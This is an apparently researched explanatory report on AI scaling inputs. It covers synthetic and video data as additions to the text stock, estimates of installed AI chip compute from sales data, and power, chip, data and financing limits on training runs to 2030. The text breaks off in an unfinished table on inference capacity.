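The developer trains the model only on the correct solutions, which are better examples than the model usually produces. Checking the solutions adds a little information that the model lacked. A right-or-wrong result carries at most one bit per attempt, however long the solution is.

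This approach has worked without human examples. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned from games against itself, and AlphaGeometry trained entirely on synthetic geometry problems and proofs. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues were unsure whether this success would extend to ordinary writing, where answers are harder to check. Developers now widely use checkable problems in reinforcement learning, but the supply depends on compute and reliable checks, so it is hard to count as part of a stock of text.

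### How much compute does synthetic data save?

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Reports Synthetic Data Gains Cut Frontier FLOP Requirements* says Epoch AI estimated that better synthetic data has cut the compute needed for a given performance by about 30%. The figure should be treated as unverified, because the article says its link to the original is unconfirmed, and the estimate does not appear in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the organisation's work on the subject from August 2025 to September 2026.

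Even if it is correct, the saving would be small compared with the growth of compute. Tech Jacks Solutions says that the gains postpone a limit on scaling by roughly 18 months, which it describes as its own interpretation. But with compute growing fourfold a year, the rate in the same article, a 30% saving is worth

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.7)}{\ln 4} \approx 0.26 \text{ years}$$

or about three months.

Estimates of savings also depend on which costs they include. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest included experiments and synthetic data generation. A developer could therefore make its final training run look cheaper by spending more on preparing data.

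### AI-written pages in later crawls

Developers also collect synthetic data unintentionally when they crawl the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of the pages in the August 2026 crawl contained AI text. This is close to the 30% share that worked best in the experiments with rephrased text, but the researchers in those experiments chose the source documents, the instructions and the share of rewrites. A developer that crawls the web controls none of these, and many AI-written pages may have no reliable source.

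Archives of older pages make collapse less likely. Common Crawl's collection of addresses grows by about 7% a year, so even if half of the new pages contained AI text, those pages would add less than 4% to the archive each year. The web as a whole therefore resembles the experiment in which synthetic data was added to human data. The problem is greater for recent facts, which appear only in newer pages, where the share of AI text is much higher.

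AI-written pages also make the stock harder to count, because deduplication can miss an article that a model has reworded. Roberts and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using only pages collected before 2023. That is sensible for an experiment, but a developer that did the same would have no new web text.

### Converting images and video into tokens

To compare images with text, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that an image is worth about 30 tokens, the geometric mean of 3 and 300. One study they cite found that an image contains at least as much information as about three tokens of text, while software that prepares images for models often uses hundreds of tokens per image.

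The paper's published stock of 300 trillion tokens corresponds to 1 trillion photographs a year for ten years. But it describes the yearly number as "a couple trillion", and 2 trillion a year would double the stock. Both figures count all the photographs people take, including many that never leave their phones, so neither is comparable with text on the public web.

For video, they began with the 500 hours that users upload to YouTube every minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the annual total in seconds is

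$$500 \times 525{,}600 \times 3{,}600 \approx 9.46 \times 10^{11}$$

They valued each second at 30 tokens, assumed ten years of uploads at this rate, and divided by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic to include other sites:

$$9.46 \times 10^{11} \times 30 \times 10 \div 0.07 \approx 4.05 \times 10^{15}$$

At the stated rate of 30 tokens a second, the total is 4,050 trillion tokens, three times the published 1,350 trillion. A rate of 10 tokens a second gives almost exactly the published figure, so the calculation probably used 10 instead of 30.

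Neither rate comes from a measurement of how much video helps a language model. Villalobos and colleagues note that most of the useful information may be in the speech. If someone talks throughout every video at 100 to 160 words a minute, speech provides about 2 to 3 tokens a second. The last column below shows the delay from adding each total to the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web, if the same share of video as of text is usable and datasets grow 2.4-fold a year.

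| Value of one second of video | YouTube, ten years | All video | Delay in full-use date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 to 3.3 tokens (speech only) | 20 to 32 trillion | 280 to 450 trillion | 6 to 9 months |
| 10 tokens (matches the published total) | 95 trillion | 1,350 trillion | 1.5 years |
| 30 tokens (the stated rate) | 284 trillion | 4,050 trillion | 2.5 years |
| 300 tokens (typical of image software) | 2,840 trillion | 40,500 trillion | 5 years |

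The traffic share is also a poor basis for estimating the total. If nearly all useful public video were on YouTube, dividing by the 7% share would overstate the stock by a factor of 14. The conversion rate is even less reliable, because plausible values for an image differ by a factor of 100. The rate also depends on what the data is used for. A lecture filmed against a blank wall may contain little beyond the words, while a silent video of someone repairing an engine could teach a model things that people rarely write down. Consecutive seconds of video often show almost the same scene, so counting each as a separate image probably overstates their value.

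Researchers could measure how much text a given amount of video can replace by training models on text with and without the video, then finding how much extra text gives the same improvement. Earlier work cited by Villalobos and colleagues found that training on an even mix of text and another kind of data can improve performance on both, but this doesn't give a general conversion rate. The rate would also differ between a model that only writes and one that controls a robot.

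New image collections, like new web pages, can include AI-generated material. In a survey reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults correctly identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. Developers therefore can't rely on people to remove AI-generated images from new collections.

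### Tokens or new information?

A token count is useful for ordinary web text, because one large sample resembles another, but it works badly for data that a developer can multiply at will. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a rewritten document averages 708 tokens and an original 1,243, so rewriting every document ten times would produce 5.7 times as many tokens as the originals contain, but few additional facts.

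Counting scientific data can make the stock look misleadingly large. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that astronomy and genomics produce data equivalent to roughly 1 million trillion tokens, almost 2,000 times the indexed web. Adding it to the stock would push back the date of full use by nearly nine years. But the data is noisy and highly repetitive, and nobody knows how much it would help a model understand language.

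A stock estimate should count each source by how much fresh human text it can replace. The effective stock already counts repeated passes over the same text this way, and the same method would value rewrites by how much they improve a model, regardless of their length. That value would differ between models, since rewritten code helps a model trained on little code much more than one trained on plenty. It would also fall as developers add more of the same material.

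Current experiments don't reliably show how much synthetic tokens are worth for training the largest models, so adding them to the 300 trillion would give a false total. It is better to treat rephrasing as a possible increase in the usable share of human text or in the value of reusing it. Transcribed speech from video can be added to the stock after the usual filtering, because it contains words that people may never have written down. Estimates should report the pictures themselves as hours of video or numbers of images until someone measures how much text they are worth.

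## How much AI compute is installed, and how much of it is usable?

AI chips are easier to count than web pages because chip companies report their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses these reports to estimate that, by the end of 2025, companies had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Perhaps 16 million H100s' worth was running, and the five leading developers probably used less than half of that.

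### From revenue to H100 equivalents

A new AI chip can be several times faster than an old one, so a simple count of chips would be misleading. Epoch AI's open database, *AI Chip Sales*, therefore counts in H100 equivalents, named after the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI weights each chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

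An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits. It is less precise than a 16-bit operation, but most chips can perform about twice as many per second. Epoch AI chose the 8-bit figure because it believes major laboratories now use 8-bit operations for training as well as for running models. The choice rarely changes the weights given to different chips much, since most chips slow down by the same factor at 16 bits.

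For Nvidia, the calculation starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware. Nvidia's comments to investors indicate how much came from each chip model, and press and analyst reports give approximate prices. Dividing each model's revenue by its price gives the number of chips sold.

The earliest entry covers the A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, in the first quarter of 2022. (It leaves out January, because the Nvidia data starts at the end of that month.) Epoch AI estimates sales of 147,645 chips, with a 90% interval of 113,423 to 191,482. At a typical price of $12,000, this corresponds to revenue of about $1.8 billion. An A100 can perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion, so the A100s count as

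$$147{,}645 \times \frac{624}{1{,}979} \approx 46{,}554$$

H100 equivalents, with an interval of 35,763 to 60,376. The world total is the sum of such entries for every chip model and quarter.

Other companies publish less, so the method depends on what each one discloses. Google, for example, buys its chips from Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that roughly $12 billion of that revenue came from Google in 2025, and calculates the price per chip from the production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. If a chip costs $5,000 to make and the margin is 60%, Google pays 5,000/(1 − 0.6) = $12,500, close to the $12,000 estimated for the TPU v7.

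The table's last column shows the computing power each company shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the largest sellers.

| Company | Main evidence for the number of chips | H100 equivalents, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue and estimated prices | 2.96 million |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue, production costs and profit margin | 0.98 million |
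| AMD | Estimated AI share of data centre revenue, and prices | 0.23 million |
| Amazon | A disclosed total for its Trainium2 chip | 0.22 million |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates of units | 0.13 million |

Company disclosures show how far such estimates can be off. Nvidia said that by October 2025 it had sold 4 million chips outside China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million from the newer Blackwell generation. The revenue method gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Since each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents, Nvidia's numbers imply about 8% more computing power than the estimate.

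The error for Amazon was much larger. Epoch AI first estimated, partly from satellite images of data centres, that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and it was relatively confident that the total exceeded 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced 1.4 million. The difference is about 0.7 million H100 equivalents, which was only about 5% of the world total at the time. Still, it shows that when researchers have no revenue figures to work from, the true number can lie well outside the range they consider likely.

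The database also leaves out chips from several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Intel. Epoch AI thinks these chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

### How large is the total?

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative AI chip sales at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power consumption of New York City. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the total at roughly 20 million for the end of 2025. Most of the increase comes from adding sales from the last months of 2025, because the Nvidia data behind the January total stopped in October.

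The database's quarterly entries add up to about 16 million H100 equivalents by September 2025, after correcting for Amazon. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips supply about 60% of this. Their 90% intervals extend from roughly 15% below the median to 17% above it, and the intervals for most other chips are wider. The total would be roughly 13 million if every entry were at the low end of its interval, and roughly 19 million if every entry were at the high end. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since some of the errors should cancel.

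Any figure for 2026 requires some extrapolation. The five companies in the table shipped 4.5 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales then grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports since 2024, the companies sold another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, which would bring the total to about 42 million by the end of September. If quarterly sales stayed flat, the total would be about 34 million.

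Two results in Epoch AI's *AI chips* support the higher total. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips reached 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the figure for the end of 2025. 8-bit computing capacity also grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that year ended in September 2026 and the growth rate covers all chips sold to date, capacity would have grown from 16 million to 42 million H100 equivalents.

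### Why the growth rate keeps changing

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI compute, which measure different things.

| Published | Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Total computing power of Nvidia chips | Since 2019 | 2.3-fold |
| Early 2026 | Quarterly sales of all major companies | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) |
| October 2026 | Quarterly sales of all major companies | 2023 | About 6-fold |
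| October 2026 | Quarterly sales of all major companies | Since 2024 | About 2.5-fold |

Fitting an exponential trend to Nvidia's sales alone, over the complete quarters from April 2022 to September 2025, also gives the higher of the rates in the first two rows, 3.3-fold growth a year. The difference between the rows is therefore not due to Nvidia's competitors growing faster than Nvidia. Faster growth during 2025 doesn't explain it either.

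The estimates differ mostly because they cover different years and because one measures sales while the other measures the accumulated total. Epoch AI's earlier estimate includes 2019 to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. The later one starts just before that rush, so the surge of 2023 has a large effect on the fitted trend. When sales suddenly accelerate, the growth rate of the accumulated total also rises more slowly than that of sales, because the total still includes all the older chips. The change from 2.3 to 3.3 is therefore largely due to a change of definition, and sales growth had actually slowed since 2023.

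Another weakness of the 3.3-fold estimate is that Amazon, AMD and Huawei enter the data only in 2024. In the database, they supply about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year, or about 20% after the Amazon correction. Epoch AI puts their share at under 10% and expects little effect on the trend. But with these companies included, a fit to the complete quarters gives 3.9-fold growth. Including the incomplete quarters at the beginning and end of the data lowers this to 3.4, close to the published rate, so the two distortions seem to have roughly cancelled out.

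The rate of 2.5-fold a year since 2024 is the best guide to recent growth. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports the same rate for the performance of the leading individual machines, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both rose about 1.6-fold a year. That study covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

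### From sold to running

Buyers have to install chips before they can use them. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale before installation begins, for example when a server manufacturer buys the chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between the recorded sale and the start of operation.

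The delay matters because so many of the chips are new. If the total grows by a factor $G$ each year and the delay is $d$ years, the share of chips already running is

$$G^{-d}$$

The total roughly tripled in 2025. With $G = 3$, 76% of the chips sold are running if the delay is one quarter, and 58% if it is two quarters. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 are similar. Of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold, about 16 million were running assuming a one-quarter delay, or 12 million assuming a two-quarter delay.

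Retirement has much less effect for now. Epoch AI assumes that a chip typically lasts three to six years, but the database doesn't subtract retired chips. The share of the total that is more than $L$ years old is $G^{-L}$, which at 2.5-fold annual growth is about 6% for three years and 0.4% for six. Based on actual sales, chips from 2022 made up only 1.4% of the total at the end of 2025 (about 0.28 million H100 equivalents), less than the 6% estimated for three years.

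Chip retirement would become important if sales stopped growing. With constant sales, the number of working chips eventually levels off at yearly sales multiplied by a chip's lifespan. Chips that last six years would then provide twice as much total computing power as chips that last three.

Researchers can also check the total by surveying the buildings that house the chips. The survey in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, at 86 locations. More than half of the total therefore rests on sales estimates alone.

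### Peak speed and useful speed

H100 equivalents measure a chip's peak calculation speed, but chips often run slower than that while they wait for data from their memory or from other chips. For example, the database counts the H200 and the H100 as one H100 equivalent each, even though the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80.

Epoch AI says converting to H100 equivalents is most accurate for training, where calculation speed is usually the main limit. When a model writes an answer, memory speed often matters more. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The total in H100 equivalents can therefore understate how quickly capacity to serve users is growing.

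Even in training, chips fall well short of their peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that peak they achieve, and the calculations in this section assume 40%. An H100's 16-bit peak is about 9.9e14 FLOP per second, half its 8-bit peak, so at 40% utilisation it runs at about 4e14 FLOP per second, the same speed as in the first worked example of a training run.

### Who uses the chips?

The leading AI laboratories use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power, owned or rented, five of these laboratories used at the end of 2025. The last column gives this as a share of the 16 million H100 equivalents that were running, assuming a one-quarter delay before chips enter use.

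| Developer | H100 equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
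| Total | 6.1 million | | 38% |

If the delay were two quarters, only 12 million H100 equivalents would have been running, and the five developers would have used about half of them. Epoch AI thinks their combined share was probably under half.

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company has disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI divides that capacity by the power each chip needs in a working server. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, which gives 690 H100 equivalents per megawatt. A Blackwell chip needs about 2,090 watts but gives 1,210 H100 equivalents per megawatt because it is faster. A typical mixture of chips gives about 945, so 1,900 megawatts would power about 1.8 million H100 equivalents, close to the published estimate of 1.74 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million.

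The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. It comes mainly from a memo to investors in which OpenAI put its competitor's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or added much of its capacity late in the year.

Owning chips is also different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. Google owned about a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025, or 5 million H100 equivalents, but around half of its AI computing power went to its cloud business. That business serves both outside customers and businesses that use Google's models. Part of the rest ran services such as recommendation systems. Meta also uses many chips to choose the posts and ads people see.

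Leading laboratories could obtain some of this capacity, but they would have to outbid its present users. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The location of chips also matters because national governments can restrict access to them. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

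### How much computing can the chips do in a year?

To find how much computation the chips can perform in a year, multiply their number by their speed, their utilisation and the 3.16e7 seconds in a year. For the 15 million H100 equivalents of January 2026, at 16 bits,

$$15 \times 10^{6} \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 3.16 \times 10^{7} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{29}$$

or roughly 2e29 FLOP a year. At 8 bits, the chips could do twice as much, about 4e29. The result treats every chip sold as running all year, so it is an upper estimate for the chips counted at that time.

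The largest published estimate for a single training run is still about 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4. All the chips together could do that much computation in less than a day. A compute-optimal run on the entire effective stock of text would need about 5e28 FLOP, which would take all the chips 97 days at 16 bits. No developer has access to all of them, so the table repeats the calculation for smaller groups of chips. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle, the Indiana data centre where Amazon's chips run Anthropic's models, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s.

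| Chips | H100 equivalents | FLOP a year at 16 bits | Time for 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4) | Time for 5e28 FLOP (all text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World total, January 2026 | 15 million | 1.9e29 | 23 hours | 97 days |
| Five leading developers | 6.1 million | 7.7e28 | 2.4 days | 8 months |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 2.2e28 | 8 days | 2.3 years |
| New Carlisle data centre | 0.7 million | 8.7e27 | 3 weeks | 5.7 years |

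Training at 8 bits with the same utilisation would halve these times. Real runs would take longer, because a developer also needs chips for experiments and for its users. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. In 2024, only about a tenth of its spending on research compute went to final training runs. If that fraction held in 2025, when the company used an average of perhaps 0.9 million H100 equivalents, its final runs that year would have taken about 6e26 FLOP in total. This is close to the estimate for Grok 4 alone, which suggests that the way developers divide their chips limits the size of a run more than the world's supply of chips does.

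A developer could instead devote half of a fleet the size of OpenAI's to one run for nine months, which would use about 8e27 FLOP at 16 bits or 1.6e28 at 8 bits. That is 16 to 33 times as much as Grok 4 used, but compute-optimal training on the whole stock of text would take three to six times as much again. With fivefold overtraining, using all the text takes about 1e28 FLOP, so the 8-bit run would be large enough. The chips in use at the end of 2025 could therefore have supported a run that used all the text, but only if a developer overtrained the model and gave up much of its other research.

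It isn't known whether anyone has trained a model at a scale between these extremes. In May 2026 Epoch AI said it had limited data on closed frontier models from after early 2025, and nobody appears to have published an estimate of the training compute of those released in 2026. If the largest training run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached 3.7e27 FLOP in October 2026. A run of that size would have occupied OpenAI's end-2025 fleet for about two months at 16-bit precision. The leading developers had enough chips for such a run, so the lack of a published estimate is only weak evidence that none took place.

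## How much more compute can be added, and what limits it?

A training run needs chips, electricity, data and fast connections between the chips, all at the same time. Forecasters therefore estimate how large a run each of these would allow on its own and take the smallest answer:

$$C_{\max} = \min(C_{\text{power}},\ C_{\text{chips}},\ C_{\text{data}},\ C_{\text{delay}})$$

A larger supply of anything else makes no difference until the tightest limit moves.

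### Four ceilings for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* applied this method in 2024. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, which would lead to a run of 2e29 FLOP by 2030. The table gives the paper's range for each limit.

| Limit | What one developer could have by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
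| Power across several regions | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data, including images and video | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Communication delay | Not a matter of supply | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each needs up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so the whole cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit operations to double that, and runs to last 3 times as long:

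$$27\ \text{MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 6\ \text{GW}$$

US data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts. Growth of 15% a year would raise that to 90 by 2030, and other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company has a third of this and puts 80% of its share into one run, it can use about 8 gigawatts, a little more than the run needs. The result depends heavily on the growth rate, because the 30 gigawatts are the difference between two large numbers. Growth of 10% a year would leave only about 11 gigawatts for AI, and growth of 30% would leave more than 130.

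Two late steps in manufacturing limited the supply of AI chips in 2024: advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory these chips use. Silicon wafers were plentiful by comparison. Making 2 million H100s would have taken only about 5% of the suitable wafers from TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow 30% to 100% a year. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. One laboratory might get a fifth of the world's supply, so the total supply would have to be about 100 million.

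Communication delay sets the highest limit on training compute. A training program processes text in batches and has to finish one batch before it starts the next. Within each batch, the chips exchange results at every layer, which takes at least 120 millionths of a second per layer. A model of 700 trillion parameters needs 1.4e16 tokens at the compute-optimal ratio, or about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens each. A nine-month run leaves a tenth of a second for each batch, enough for about 850 layers. Epoch AI calculated that this is roughly the largest model developers could train in that time, at 6e31 FLOP. In another of its examples, slower links between servers lower the limit to 7e30 FLOP.

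Power had the lowest estimated limit. For a training run spread across several regions, the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale is 2e29 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that runs of this size would probably be feasible, but only by training on images and video as well, because text alone would have allowed only about 8e28 FLOP. If the ranges are 80% intervals with independent, log-normal errors, the chance that power, chips and data all allow 2e29 FLOP is about one in three, compared with one in two for power alone.

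### What companies had built by 2026

By November 2026, the largest site had reached the low end of the range for 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene at 824. These figures cover only the computing hardware. Including cooling and other overheads, as the 2024 definition does, adds about a fifth and brings New Carlisle to 1.2 gigawatts. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

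The largest planned site in the ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI reports that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that trend continued from New Carlisle, the record would be about 3.7 gigawatts by the same quarter, which is more than any current project is due to reach. Companies still have a little time to start a bigger one, because the fastest projects go from empty land to a working data centre in under two years.

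Epoch AI finds that computing power at the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, while electrical power grows 2.3-fold a year. Computing power per watt at the record sites therefore rose about 1.4-fold a year, faster than the 1.28-fold that the 2024 analysis assumed for chips. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents the following month. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform about 1e28 FLOP in nine months at 16 bits, or 2e28 at 8 bits. This agrees with the 2024 estimate of 1e28 for a one-gigawatt site. Meta's Hyperion, planned to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028, could perform up to 7e28, slightly less than the 8e28 that the 2024 analysis gave as the limit for text alone.

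Getting a grid connection remains difficult. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), developers of the biggest campuses proposed in 2025 plan to build and run their own off-grid power supply, while smaller campuses would combine the grid with generation on site. Companies may never build some of these campuses, but the plans suggest that developers would rather pay for their own power stations than wait for the grid.

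Chip sales indirectly indicate how fast packaging and memory production are growing, since every AI chip needs both. Epoch AI measured 2.5-fold annual growth in sales. If a chip of a given area became 1.35 times as powerful each year, the total area of chips sold grew about 1.85-fold annually. That is near the top of the range Epoch AI projected in 2024, so manufacturers have evidently expanded both packaging and memory production quickly. Individual suppliers can grow even faster for a time. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Some of that increase may have come at the expense of other companies that use the same packaging lines.

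### Who pays for the chips?

The 2024 analysis left open whether investors would provide the hundreds of billions of dollars that such growth requires. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a test case, Anthropic's $50 billion infrastructure plan. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan in November 2025, and investors have since provided nearly $50 billion in debt.

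About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. A company set up for the purpose buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the debt Broadcom supports carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without support carries 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, with similar support from Google. Together, the chip and data-centre loans come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt.

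That is close to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate, cited by The Information, that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. The Information nevertheless describes capital as the main bottleneck, in an article about a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI computing power. Both accounts could be right. Anthropic was able to borrow so much because Broadcom and Google guaranteed much of the debt, and a smaller company may not find such a guarantor.

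Money could become a tighter limit by the end of the decade. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, making them more dependent on borrowing or savings. Investment in computing infrastructure had doubled to 1.4% of US GDP. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years (the rate in the 2024 analysis), spending would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year. If the economy also grows 5% a year, including inflation, the share would reach about 11% of GDP by early 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers continued growth feasible but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible causes of a slowdown.

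### A forecast of 100 million H100 equivalents

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projects the supply of chips more directly, from two growth rates. Each year, chips of a given area would become 1.35 times as powerful, in line with the historical trend, and manufacturers would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Together, these rates multiply total computing power by about 2.2 a year, which Dean rounds to 2.25. At that rate, the world total would rise about tenfold, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

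The 1.65 comes from packaging and memory. Dean expected manufacturers to double the capacity of both each year, but divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make and more of them fail. In the forecast for 2027, factories make chips with the total area of 25 million H100s and 2.4 times the computing power for the same area, which adds 60 million H100 equivalents that year.

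The table compares this with the sales estimates. The figures for 2026 and 2027 assume that quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold a year from 4.5 million H100 equivalents in late 2025. The last column assumes that chips start running one quarter after sale.

| End of year | Dean's forecast | Sold | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | About 7 million | Not calculated |
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 16 million |
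| 2026 | 40 million | 53 million (extrapolated) | 42 million (extrapolated) |
| 2027 | 100 million | 135 million (extrapolated) | 107 million (extrapolated) |

The forecast has held up well so far, partly because two errors cancelled out. Dean started from too high a total for 2024 and then assumed too little growth. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025, while Dean forecast that it would roughly double. If sales stay on trend, the 100 million H100 equivalents that would be needed by 2030 according to the 2024 analysis will exist before the end of 2027. Even if quarterly sales stopped growing at the end of 2026, the total sold would reach about 98 million by the end of 2027.

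A single developer's compute can grow faster than the world total if the developer takes a larger share of it. Dean expected the leading company's share to grow 1.5-fold a year, which would make its compute grow 3.4-fold a year. OpenAI's compute grew slightly faster, about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. This cannot last, because OpenAI used about 11% of running chips at the end of 2025. If its compute kept growing fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, it would need every AI chip in the world by late 2030.

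### Is demand outrunning supply?

Developers also need chips to serve users, which leaves fewer for training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion parameters. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The model processes a user's whole prompt at once, and calculation speed limits this stage. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each token the chips have to read the parameters from memory again, so memory speed usually limits the second stage. Consider a rack of 72 chips that serves $B$ users at once, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. The calculations take $1.5B$ milliseconds, and moving the data takes $869 + 0.5B$. The rack can do both at the same time, so the total is whichever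 is longer:

$$t = \max(1.5B,\ 869 + 0.5B)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

With 400 users, moving the data takes 1,069 milliseconds, and the rack writes 400,000 tokens in that time, or about 374,000 a second. The two times are equal at 869 users, where output reaches its maximum of about 670,000 tokens a second. Adding users beyond that would make each user wait longer without increasing output.

Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI adjusted the model to match 111 test runs, in which chips achieved about 65% of their stated calculation speed and 30% of their stated memory speed. It also allowed for a common technique in which a small language model drafts several tokens for the large one to check. These adjustments give 400,000 tokens a second for a GB200 rack. The world's 27,000 GB200 racks could generate about 11 billion tokens a second, and adding the GB300 racks brings the total to about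 20 billion.

Longer prompts reduce this sharply, to 6 billion output tokens a second with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Much of the fall comes from counting only the output. Including the prompts, the chips process 180 billion tokens a second in the first case and 65 billion in the last, less than a threefold difference.

Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Current demand could be anywhere from 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. If $S$ is capacity and $D$ is demand, demand catches up after

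$$T = \frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln(10/3.4)}$$

years. The table treats all the estimates as if they applied at the end of 2025.

| Prompt length | Capacity, output tokens a second | Date if demand starts at 200 million | Date if demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
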